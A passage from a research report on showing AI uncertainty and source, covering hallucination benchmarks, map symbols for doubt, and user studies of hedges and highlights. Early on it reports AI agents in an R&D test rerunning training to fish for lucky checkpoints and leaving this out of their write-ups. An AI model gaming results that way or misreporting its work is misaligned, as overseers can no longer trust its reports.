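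Invented actions are easier to expose than invented facts, because a log of tool calls shows whether the software ran anything. But the log can't show whether the content of a real action was sound. In the experiment AI Digest described, agents wrote roughly 300 emails but invented most of the addresses. A log would have confirmed that the agents wrote the emails, but not that the addresses were real.

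A report can also mislead without containing any false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to develop a new training method. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that scored higher by chance.

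Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them. Both described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods achieved little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had used. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. Every training run was real, so a label on each sentence could have been accurate while the report as a whole was misleading. A reader would have needed a list of all the runs, including those left out of the results.

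### How often current models invent answers

Published rates depend heavily on how a test treats refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not right, including refusals and partial answers.

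In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The published scores make it possible to estimate what happened to every 100 questions for two of these models:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | About 59 | 68 |
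| Wrong | About 5 | About 22 |
| Declined or partly right | About 37 | About 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | About 69% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | About 7% | About 24% |

Fable 5.1's rate means that when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 69% of the time instead of declining. It doesn't mean that 69% of all its answers were wrong. Users would probably care more about the last row. Gemini 4 Argon had a very low rate, but it was not among the three models with the highest net scores, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

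Models have improved on this test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, giving about as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score is now 54, even though version 1.1 lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

None of these rates measures invention exactly, because the tests grade whether an answer is true, not where it came from. In February 2026, Monperrus found that several models, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not hallucinate at all about his life, but questions about one person can't establish a general rate.

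Companies' own figures can also change quickly. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September. Within about two hours, OpenAI lowered the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance, and it kept changing the figure afterwards.

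## Visual marks of doubt and what readers make of them

An assistant can mark a sentence with a colour, an underline, a blurred edge or a small symbol. The mark fails if the reader misunderstands it, even when the software has classified the sentence correctly. Cartographers have tested such marks for decades, mostly as signs of confidence or data quality, and researchers have recently begun to test them on AI text.

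### The properties of a symbol

In 1967 the French cartographer Jacques Bertin argued that designers build every graphic from seven basic properties, now called visual variables: location, size, hue, value (how light or dark a colour is), grain (how coarse a texture is), orientation and shape. Joel Morrison later suggested adding saturation (how vivid a colour is) and arrangement (how regularly the parts of a symbol are laid out). Alan MacEachren added fuzziness, resolution and transparency, which computer graphics had made practical.

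Bertin also judged whether each visual variable suited numbers, ordered levels or categories. Confidence has ordered levels, such as "fairly sure" and "very sure". Origin has categories with no natural order, such as retrieved, recalled and inferred, so a variable that works well for confidence may be a poor choice for origin.

A designer also has to decide which kind of uncertainty to show. MacEachren, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization*, set out a grid of nine kinds, each of which can affect where something is, when it happened or what it is like. The grid has 27 cells, with an example in each:

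| Kind of uncertainty | Space | Time | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Coordinates of buildings | Plus or minus a day | Counts |
| Precision | To one degree | Once a day | To the nearest 1,000 |
| Completeness | 20% cloud cover | 5 samples out of 100 | 75% of places reporting |
| Consistency | "From" a place or "for" it | Five sources give one day, two another | Several classifiers |
| Lineage | Number of input sources | Number of steps | Transformations |
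| Currency | Age of the map | Time since collection | Census data |
| Credibility | Knowledge of the place | Reliability of a model | Analyst or informant |
| Subjectivity | Local or outsider | Expert or trainee | Fact or guess |
| Interrelatedness | Sources close together | Reports close in time | Same author |

Several rows describe where a statement came from more than how certain it is. "Fact or guess" is close to the difference between a recalled and an invented statement, and "same author" applies when five news sites all repeat one council notice.

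MacEachren and his co-authors did not test these rows separately. To keep the work manageable, they reduced the nine kinds to accuracy, precision and "trustworthiness", which combined aspects of the other seven. They defined trustworthiness as the dependability of the source or the user's confidence in the information, so their results can't show whether a symbol suits source dependability better than user confidence.

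### Which symbols look uncertain

In the first experiment, 72 people who studied or worked with geographic information rated how logical 76 sets of symbols were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each set had three symbols running from uncertain to certain. Twenty-two sets varied only one visual variable each, and each variable was shown in both directions. For example, the fuzziest symbol stood for the least certain data in one set and the most certain in another. The researchers left out resolution because it applies only to lines and images.

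| Average rating | Variable | Direction that people found logical for "less certain" |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | Fuzziness | Fuzzier |
| Above 5 | Location | Further from the centre |
| Above 5 | Value | Lighter |
| 4 to 5 | Arrangement | Less orderly |
| 4 to 5 | Size | Smaller |
| 4 to 5 | Transparency | More obscured |
| Below 4 | Saturation, hue, orientation, shape | Neither |

(The written results do not include a rating for the eleventh variable, grain.) The low rating for saturation was surprising because cartographers had often recommended pale colours for uncertain data.

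The other 54 sets stood for particular kinds of uncertainty, such as the precision of a date. Half were abstract, like a bar with tick marks, and half were pictorial, like an hourglass or a smiley face. The pictorial sets were rated slightly higher on average (5.13 compared with 4.98), but the advantage was clear for only one of the nine kinds tested, the accuracy of a position. For three kinds, the abstract sets scored slightly higher.

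These ratings measure how well a symbol fits a meaning people already know. The screen showed the label "uncertain" at one end of every set and "certain" at the other, so nobody had to work out what a fuzzy circle meant. A reader who sees an unlabelled blurred word in an assistant's answer might think the screen is faulty.

The second experiment tested performance. Thirty people with similar backgrounds saw pairs of map regions, each containing nine symbols, and clicked the region whose information was less certain overall. Each person did this 240 times, using the best-rated abstract and pictorial symbols and two others. Before each trial, a legend showed the order of the three symbols.

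Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between pictorial and abstract symbols. Pictorial symbols did significantly better for two kinds of uncertainty, and abstract ones did significantly better for one. People took an average of 3.8 seconds with pictorial symbols and 3.1 with abstract ones, although they took longer with the abstract symbols for three kinds of uncertainty. A picture that needs interpreting may be a poor choice for an answer with a mark on every sentence.

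Hue and shape may still suit origin labels despite their low ratings. Participants judged whether these variables could show more or less certainty, and a square doesn't obviously look more certain than a triangle. Mapmakers commonly use hue and shape to separate categories, such as schools and hospitals, which is closer to what an origin label does. Fuzziness would be riskier, because an assistant that blurred every recalled statement would make "Paris is the capital of France" look doubtful.

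### Textures, stars and the forecast cone

Electronic sea charts use groups of stars to show how well an area was surveyed, with more stars for better data. Most mariners polled by the International Hydrographic Organization said they did not use this display. The organization's committees have decided to replace the stars in its new grading scheme, which runs from 1 for the best data to 5 for the worst.

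Kastrisios and Ware (2022), in *Subjective and Objective Evaluation of Data Quality Visualization Methods on Navigational Charts*, propose textures made of lines or dots that a navigator can count. Single lines mark an area of grade 1, pairs of lines mark grade 2, and so on. Another version uses clusters of one to five dots. The patterns get denser as the data get worse, so the areas that need the most care stand out. The textures are see-through so that they don't hide the depths on the chart.

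Researchers compared two designs, lines and dot clusters, with opaque colours, transparent colours, and a mixture of colours and textures. Professionals in the field ranked lines first and dot clusters second. *Textures for coding bathymetric data quality sectors on electronic navigational chart displays* (2023), the fuller account of the survey, reports the same preference. In a laboratory test on artificial charts, however, people read the dot clusters fastest and with the fewest errors. The mixture of colours and textures, which had failed on most of the survey questions, also did better in the laboratory, so people's preferences were an imperfect guide to how well they would read a mark.

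The survey also included one question with a right answer, and colour schemes did considerably worse on it than in the laboratory. Kastrisios and Ware attribute this to some grades being missing from the display. A medium shade is hard to identify without the lighter and darker ones beside it, whereas readers can count three dots without seeing the other grades. Many AI answers would have the same problem. If only one sentence in an answer has an orange background, the reader can't tell whether that is the strongest warning the system gives or the mildest.

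Opaque colours did well at drawing attention to poor data, which seems to contradict the low rating for hue in the earlier experiment. Kastrisios and Ware suggest the colours worked because the designers had chosen a range from cold for good data to warm for bad. People already associate red and orange with danger, so these hues have an order that most hues lack.

The hurricane forecast cone is a well-known mark of doubt that many people misunderstand. The US National Hurricane Center has long drawn it around the expected path of a storm's centre. The cone widens with time because forecasts are less accurate further ahead, and forecasters set its width so that about two-thirds of their past errors would fall inside. It doesn't show the size of the storm. Wind and flooding often reach places outside it, and the centre itself can leave it. Yet many people take the widening to mean that the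 storm will grow, or believe that places outside the cone are safe.

Readers reasonably assume that a larger shape on a weather map means a larger storm, so they misread the forecast cone, whose width shows uncertainty about the storm's path. Designers of AI labels could make the same mistake with text styles that already have a meaning. Italics mark emphasis and titles, and blue underlining marks a link. Grey type often marks something unimportant or unavailable, so a reader might skip a grey sentence that the designer wanted them to check.

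### Doubt about the data and doubt about the mapmaker

Companies may worry that visible doubt will make people trust their assistants less. Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, tested this on maps with 161 people in the United States. Each person saw six maps of US states, on subjects such as housing and crime, where the size of the circle on each state showed a value. For 79 people, the circles had sharp, slightly fuzzy or very fuzzy edges depending on how uncertain the value was, and a legend explained this. The other 82 saw ordinary circles.

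After each map, participants rated how well 12 adjectives, such as "accurate", "reliable" and "honest", described it. The researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7 and calculated how the marks changed the odds of a higher score. An odds ratio below 1 means less trust.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| All maps with fuzziness, against ordinary maps | 0.37 |
| Mostly moderate uncertainty, against mostly low | 0.47 |
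| Mostly high uncertainty, against mostly low | 0.32 |
| Mostly low uncertainty, against ordinary maps | 0.61 (not significant) |

Trust fell as uncertainty rose. Srivastava and colleagues describe low uncertainty as neutral for trust, but the result is also compatible with a moderate loss, since the estimated odds were 39% lower and the experiment may have been too small to confirm a drop. It provided no evidence that showing a little uncertainty makes people trust a map more.

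A fall in trust is not necessarily bad, because readers should trust a map less when its data are poor, and these readers adjusted their trust to the amount of fuzziness they saw. The experiment couldn't show whether they adjusted it by the right amount, because the researchers assigned the uncertainty levels artificially and nobody had to make a decision with the maps. Srivastava and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which weather maps with a forecast range led to better precautions without reducing trust, measured by whether people would use the same type of forecast again.

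Ratings for "error-free", "correct" and "accurate" fell the most, while those for "fair" and "honest" did not change significantly. Readers seem to have doubted the numbers more than they doubted the mapmakers. This suggests that marking doubtful sentences might not make an AI assistant seem dishonest. But every map named its data source, often an official body such as the Census Bureau, and readers may be less generous to a chatbot.

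### Marks of confidence on AI text

A map symbol usually stands for one value, but an AI answer can contain dozens of claims, so a designer can mark the whole answer, each step of its argument or each word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these options in a study of 192 people in the United States. Nearly all were graduates, and none had medical jobs.

Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI answer, which was right for four questions and wrong for the other four. They could open the links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no marks, and the other three saw the same text with one of these displays:

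- Whole answer: a red bar showed the model's stated uncertainty about its answer.
- Relations: a diagram connected the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty percentage for each.
- Words: a red background got darker as the model's probability for the word got lower. Readers could hide the fainter marks.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct final answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
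|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Relations | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marks on words increased overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people did not get better at spotting errors. People may have agreed more because a few red words made the rest of the answer look approved. The marks may also have been on the wrong words, since a model can give a word a low probability because several other words would have worked just as well.

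The diagram of relations had a different effect. People who saw it opened a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The paper's text and table give different figures for some of this behaviour, but both show less checking. These people seem to have examined the diagram instead of outside sources, although it came from the same model as the answer. They were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no marks.

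Participants checked less, but their accuracy did not fall significantly, possibly because the questions were so hard that checking helped little. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finer marks. The three displays looked different, and the word marks used the model's probabilities while the other two used its own statements about its uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that real systems would differ in the same ways, but a better diagram or a better measure of uncertainty could have changed the results. All the marks showed how confident the model was, and none showed what a claim was based on.

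### Highlighting errors or hiding them

If software detects that part of an answer may be false, it could remove that part instead of marking it. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared five displays with 148 employees of their company, IBM, in 22 countries. Each participant read four short biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. On average, 43% of the individual claims in the biographies were wrong. After reading each biography, the participant judged whether a statement about the person was true, and could open the Wikipedia article to check.

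The table gives the average trust in the system, from 1 to 5, and the share of statements that people judged correctly.

| Display | Example | Trust | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | "moving to Paris in 1950" | 3.22 | 78% |
| False parts highlighted in orange | The same words, with the error marked | 3.23 | 66% |
| True parts highlighted in blue | The same words, with the error left plain | 3.31 | 78% |
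| False parts removed | "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| False parts made vague | "moving to another country in the 1950s" | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing errors or making them vague produced significantly more trust than the other displays, and significantly better judgments than orange highlighting. Highlighting the errors did no better than leaving them unmarked, and the lower figure of 66% could be due to chance. This is surprising because the highlights were always right. The researchers took them from facts people had already checked by hand.

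The task favoured hiding, however, because the false statements that participants had to judge came from the original biographies. Participants who saw the edited version had not read these claims, so they would find them easier to reject than participants who had just read them in the unmarked or highlighted version. The result shows that people are less likely to believe an error they never see, but not that they understand a gap better than a highlight.

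Hiding passages also depends on choosing the right ones. Do and Geyer acknowledge that an imperfect detector could remove true information and warn against applying their findings to flawed systems or high-stakes decisions. Readers can at least see a highlighted passage and disagree with the mark. If the software deletes the passage, they see only that something is missing, and if it makes the passage vague, they may not notice any change.

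Vagueness also makes an invented statement harder to recognise. In the footbridge answer, the software could change "In 2019 the engineers Pell Orchard found corrosion in its main beams" to "Engineers have inspected the bridge in the past". The new sentence is probably true, since most bridges get inspected, but the system still has no source for it, and the wording doesn't show the reader this.

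### Helping readers choose what to check

Readers rarely have time to check a whole answer, so a mark can be useful if it directs them to the sentence that needs checking. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system designed to do this. The system highlights doubtful words, sentences or connections between claims, and lists them in order of priority. Selecting one opens a card that explains what may be wrong and suggests how to check it.

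Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used U-Lens for one long AI answer and a simpler display for another. The simpler display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants imagined they were preparing background material for a teammate, and they could check only five items in each answer, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
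|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments about the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% (difference not significant) |

With U-Lens, people wasted almost none of their checks and rated the work as less demanding. Thirteen of the 18 said the system drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a person's birthplace.

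This seems to conflict with the medical experiment, in which marks on single words didn't help people find errors, but the tasks were different. Here participants were asked to look for errors, and the system ranked the marks and explained each one. The comparison can't show which of these features helped, because the simpler display had none of them. U-Lens also used a separate program that the researchers trained to estimate whether a claim had factual support, so its marks were probably better than raw word probabilities.

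The main drawback was that some participants, by their own account, read the unmarked text less carefully. One said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence U-Lens had not marked. Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra effort checking whether the system had left something out. Mei and colleagues counted wasted checks, but judging this risk would also require a count of the errors people missed in unmarked sentences. Unmarked solid lines on geologic maps carry the same risk.

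Like the displays in the medical and biography experiments, U-Lens shows how likely a claim is to be right, but not where the claim came from.

### Marks that show origin

*UncertaintyVis* (Zhang, Aurelia and Tang, 2026) describes a system that draws charts from a text and marks the origin of the numbers. If the text says that a university has 10,000 students and that 6,000 of them study engineering, the system can draw a bar for the 4,000 in other subjects, a number the text doesn't state. It fills this bar with diagonal hatching and puts a yellow question mark beside it. Clicking the question mark shows the original sentence and the subtraction.

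Such a mark would often be needed. The researchers found 211 numerical expressions with some uncertainty in 12 news articles, reports and academic papers, and about three-quarters involved a value or category that the reader had to infer. The system uses other marks too, such as a wavy top on a bar for "nearly 70,000" square metres and "N/A" for an improvement mentioned without a figure.

Twelve people tried to match charts with the texts they were based on. They chose the right text for a chart 85% of the time and the right chart for a text 76% of the time. Marks on bar and pie charts worked consistently, but those on line charts need a new design. The scores combine results for all the marks. Matching is also easier than interpretation because the choices give clues, so a person could match a hatched bar with the right sentence without knowing that hatching meant "inferred". Three-quarters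 of the participants preferred the marked charts to plain text, but they may have liked having a chart rather than the marks themselves.

The yellow question mark may also suggest doubt about the figure of 4,000, when the designers wanted to show only that the system had calculated it. If every student is either in engineering or not, that figure is as certain as the two numbers it came from.

*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested marks on quotations, which software can check against a document. Twenty-six creative professionals, including film-makers and journalists, used an assistant to develop climate stories from 162 research documents. The assistant supported its suggestions with quotations and numbered citations. Each person tried two versions. In one, software compared every quotation with its source and underlined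 it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking the underline opened the document at the quoted passage.

The warnings were reliable. Of 1,340 quotations, the software marked 84 as yellow or red, and when the researchers reviewed these by hand, 79 had something wrong with them:

| What the researchers found | Quotations |
|---|---|
| Fabricated | 37 |
| Attributed to the wrong source | 36 |
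| Paraphrased instead of quoted | 6 |
| Correct, so the warning was false | 5 |

This is 94% precision, far higher than that of the methods for detecting whether a model took a number from memory. The software had the documents and only needed to compare text. The researchers did not review the green quotations in the same way, so the figures don't show how many bad quotations the software missed.

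People noticed the underlines and paid more attention to the warnings. Among the 18 people who hovered over both strong and weaker matches, each weaker match received 3.24 hovers on average, compared with 0.86 for each strong one. Trust in the system rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale.

The effect on checking is less clear. The average number of hovers on citations rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person, but 525 of the 555 hovers in the marked version were on the coloured underlines, which the plain version did not have. The other 30 were on numbered citations, about 1.2 per person, which is fewer than in the plain version. People opened source documents 2.6 times on average, compared with 1.8 in the plain version, but this difference was not significant. Only visits of under 30 seconds clearly increased. The marked version also had clickable quotations and a diagram of the documents,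 so the colours alone may not explain the changes, although only six people clicked anything in the diagram.

Short visits may be enough to confirm a quotation but not to find out whether the source is right, and a green underline doesn't show that either. One participant trusted the system more on seeing a confidence score of 100%, while another thought some of its answers about hydrogen were wrong. Both reactions could be reasonable, because the score measured only whether the quoted words matched the document. Xu and colleagues call these colours "confidence indicators", and one participant compared them to a traffic light. Most people take a green light to mean that it is safe to go ahead, but here green meant only that the quotation was probably genuine. A short label such as "quotation found in source" would make that limit easier to see.

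## Words that signal doubt or source and how people read them

Written labels have an advantage over colours and underlines because readers already know the words. But English has two families of words for qualifying a statement. Confidence words, such as "probably" and "possibly", grade how likely it is to be true. Ground words, such as "the notice says" and "I worked out", name what it rests on. Each sentence of the footbridge answer could have either kind:

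| Ground | With a confidence word | With ground words |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | It certainly closed on 3 March. | The council's notice says it closed on 3 March. |
| Recalled | It probably dates from 1932. | From memory, it dates from 1932. |
| Inferred | It was probably about 94 years old. | I worked out from those dates that it was about 94. |
| Predicted | It will probably reopen by summer. | Going by similar repairs, it should reopen by summer. |
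| Invented | Engineers possibly found corrosion. | I am guessing that engineers found corrosion. |

"Probably" fits three of these sentences for different reasons, so a resident can't tell from it whether to look for a better source, check a subtraction or wait and see.

Some words signal both source and doubt. "Apparently" indicates that the speaker has only indirect evidence, and it often suggests doubt as well. Likewise, "The bridge must have closed" presents the closure as an inference and sounds less certain than "The bridge closed".

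### Languages that require speakers to mark the ground

English speakers can make a statement without indicating how they know it. In some other languages, the grammar marks the source of evidence, a feature linguists call evidentiality. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* compares 418 languages and counts 181 with no such markers, 166 that mark only indirect evidence and 71 that mark both direct and indirect evidence, so 57% have some marking. *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?* (Tosun, Vaid and Geraci, 2013) puts the share at about a quarter of the world's languages. The estimates probably differ because linguists disagree about what counts as a marker.

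Turkish speakers have to choose between two endings when they talk about the past, -di and -miş, whose vowels and consonants change to suit the verb. *Children’s Understanding of Source Reliability and Knowledge Generalizability from Grammatical Cues* (Ataman-Devrim, Soley and Aksu-Koç, 2025) gives the example of a cat that spilled some milk. A speaker who saw the spill says "Kedi sütü döktü", while one who found paw prints beside the milk, or heard about it, says "Kedi sütü dökmüş". A resident who watched workers close a footbridge could say "Köprü kapandı", and one who had only heard about the closure would say "Köprü kapanmış". An assistant that has read a council notice about the closure is in the same position as the second resident.

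The two endings don't match the six grounds of an assistant's statements. The ending -miş covers both hearsay and inference, which listeners tell apart from context. Speakers also use it for surprises, folktales and dreams. -di covers events the speaker witnessed and anything the speaker accepts as established fact. Neither ending marks a statement that the speaker has made up and presents as knowledge.

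The Turkish endings mark the basis for a statement, but listeners also use them to judge how reliable it is. In earlier experiments that Ataman-Devrim and colleagues review, adults judged statements with -di more reliable than hearsay with -miş. They also considered an inference from visible traces more certain than hearsay, although both take -miş.

Children seem to find it easier to judge which kind of evidence is more reliable than to use that judgment when learning something new. Ataman-Devrim and colleagues tested 96 children aged four and six, and both age groups judged inference more reliable than hearsay. The children then learned that an unfamiliar toy called a "blicket" was magnetic. Some heard this as an inference, some as hearsay and some as a general fact about blickets. Neither age group was more likely to assume that other blickets were magnetic after an inference than after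 hearsay.

Readers may also forget the ending. Tosun and colleagues showed people 30 sentences for three seconds each, telling them it was a comprehension test. Half the Turkish sentences had one ending and half had the other. The English versions used either the plain past tense or an added word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly". After a five-minute break, people took a surprise test on which sentences they had seen and in which form. The table covers only the sentences they recognised, so guessing between the two forms would be right 50% of the time.

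| Readers | Correctly remembered the witnessed form | Correctly remembered the reported form |
|---|---|---|
| 26 who spoke only Turkish | 64.6% | 42.2% |
| 29 who also spoke English, tested in Turkish | 67.4% | 39.6% |
| 21 who spoke only English | 62.3% | 66.0% |

The Turkish readers remembered most of the reported sentences as witnessed. Tosun and colleagues conclude that a grammar that requires speakers to mark their source leads people to favour first-hand information in memory and discount the rest. But the average of the two columns is only about 53% for both Turkish groups, compared with 64% for the English speakers. The Turkish readers may instead have forgotten many of the endings and assumed the witnessed form. Some later experiments in Turkish found that people recalled material equally well with either ending.

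An English word such as "reportedly" is also easier to notice than a verb ending, which may explain why the English speakers remembered reported sentences better. If so, readers could easily forget a short label that appears on every sentence of an assistant's answer. They might then repeat a rumour as fact, as models sometimes do when they summarise.

### How widely people differ over confidence words

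*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews decades of research on what people mean by words that signal doubt. In the studies it cites, "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If an assistant wrote that the footbridge would "possibly" reopen by summer, one resident might take that to mean it was unlikely and renew a bus pass, while another might not.

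People also interpret the same word differently depending on the event it describes. They take it to mean a higher probability when the event is more common or, between equally common events, when the consequences are worse. For example, readers in one study took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the study presented both as equally common. One explanation is that people tend to soften bad news, and listeners allow for this. If an assistant uses "possible" in the same way for good and bad news, a reader who makes that allowance will overestimate the danger.

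Numbers avoid some of this. Ulmer and colleagues report that listeners tend to prefer numbers, while speakers tend to prefer words. But people treat multiples of five as approximate and other numbers as precise, so a reader may assume that "a 63% chance" comes from a careful calculation when the model wrote the number without calculating it.

People also vary in how they read hedges written by AI. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 scores from crowd workers, who rated how much confidence hedged sentences expressed. They used the more careful workers to set an acceptable range for each level of confidence, and only about a quarter of all the scores fell within it. Some of the scores outside the range came from careless workers, and some sentences may not have expressed the level of confidence the researchers had asked the models for.

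*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI answer that began with a particular phrase:

| Opening of the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

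Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be only four responses and could be due to chance, but the gap between the first and last phrases could not. An assistant may do better with two or three clearly different phrases than with a dozen that differ only slightly, especially because models don't use their hedges consistently.

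### AI answers in different languages

A hedge can also convey less doubt when translated. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. They saw only the start of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", so they had to decide from the wording whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

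People relied on Japanese answers more than on English ones at every level of expressed confidence, including when the answer began with a hedge. They relied less on confident answers in German than in English, while French and English differed little. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a Japanese reader has less reason to take a hedge as a sign of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese. When the researchers prompted it to express its confidence, 59% of its Japanese expressions conveyed weak confidence, compared with about 4% of its English ones.

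Confident errors remained a risk in Japanese despite the extra hedging. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of confidently worded answers that were wrong by the share that people relied on. For GPT-4o, this gave 11.7% in Japanese (14.85% × 78.91%) and 7.5% in English (11.26% × 66.34%). The calculation combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions, and it leaves out how often the model sounds confident. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models will have different error rates, but how Japanese readers interpret hedges has probably changed less.

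### Hedges that make people check

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on how an assistant's hedges affect people's decisions. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other. Everyone could search the web.

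| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Even with hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI.

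The improvement is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. Hedging could still help by making people more cautious, since half of the answers were wrong. People in the first-person group reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly make people check correct answers.

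Participants also had to infer why the system was unsure, because the hedges gave no reason. With the impersonal wording, 51.5% thought the system had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was inherently hard, compared with 41.3% with the first-person wording. More people blamed the AI's limits with the first-person wording (20.7%) than with the impersonal wording (7.4%). A few participants thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. Turkish listeners use a ground marker to judge confidence. Readers may likewise use a confidence word to guess the ground, and naming the ground would leave them less to guess.

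First-person hedges are more effective than impersonal ones but may appeal less to companies. On a five-point scale, people's willingness to use the system was 3.25 without hedges, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

### How accurate a hedge needs to be

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether it matters which statements a system hedges. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, finds and places it. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen. If there are two pink spirals, for example, the AI may pick the wrong one and reply only that it has placed the pink spiral.

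In the experiment, 210 people took the place of the person giving instructions. They read the conversation up to one of the AI's replies and then chose whether to accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
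|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Reply with an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original reply, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

In the third version, the researchers used the correct solutions to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. People accepted the hedged placements 34% of the time, down from 59% with the description alone. Overall, people in this group judged the placements about as well as those who could see the board.

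A real system doesn't have the solutions, so for the fourth version the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were widely spread. Of these hedges, 69% were on wrong placements. Acceptance of those placements fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the right placements that were hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%.

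A precision of 69% is only slightly better than random, because about 64% of all the placements were wrong and hedges placed at random would therefore have had a precision of about 64%. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on these placements, which is no better than chance. The experiment therefore compares perfect hedges with almost uninformative ones, and doesn't show how people would respond to a good but imperfect system.

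The figures still give a rough idea of the accuracy a hedge needs. A hedge on a wrong placement reduced acceptance by about 16 percentage points, and a hedge on a right one reduced it by about 37. Let p be the share of hedges that are on wrong placements. If accepting a wrong piece and refusing a right one are equally bad, the hedges help when

16p > 37(1 − p),

which means p must be above about 0.70. If accepting a wrong piece is three times as bad, the threshold is about 0.44. The estimates are imprecise, and the calculation may exaggerate the harm from mistaken hedges, because people who refused a right piece could ask the AI to explain and then accept it.

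The threshold is higher than the 0.50 that the earlier rule for memory warnings gives when both errors are equally bad. That rule assumes every correct warning prevents the harm from a missed error, but here many people accepted the wrong piece despite the hedge. Developers therefore need to know how readers react to a label as well as how often it is right.

### What readers assume about unmarked statements

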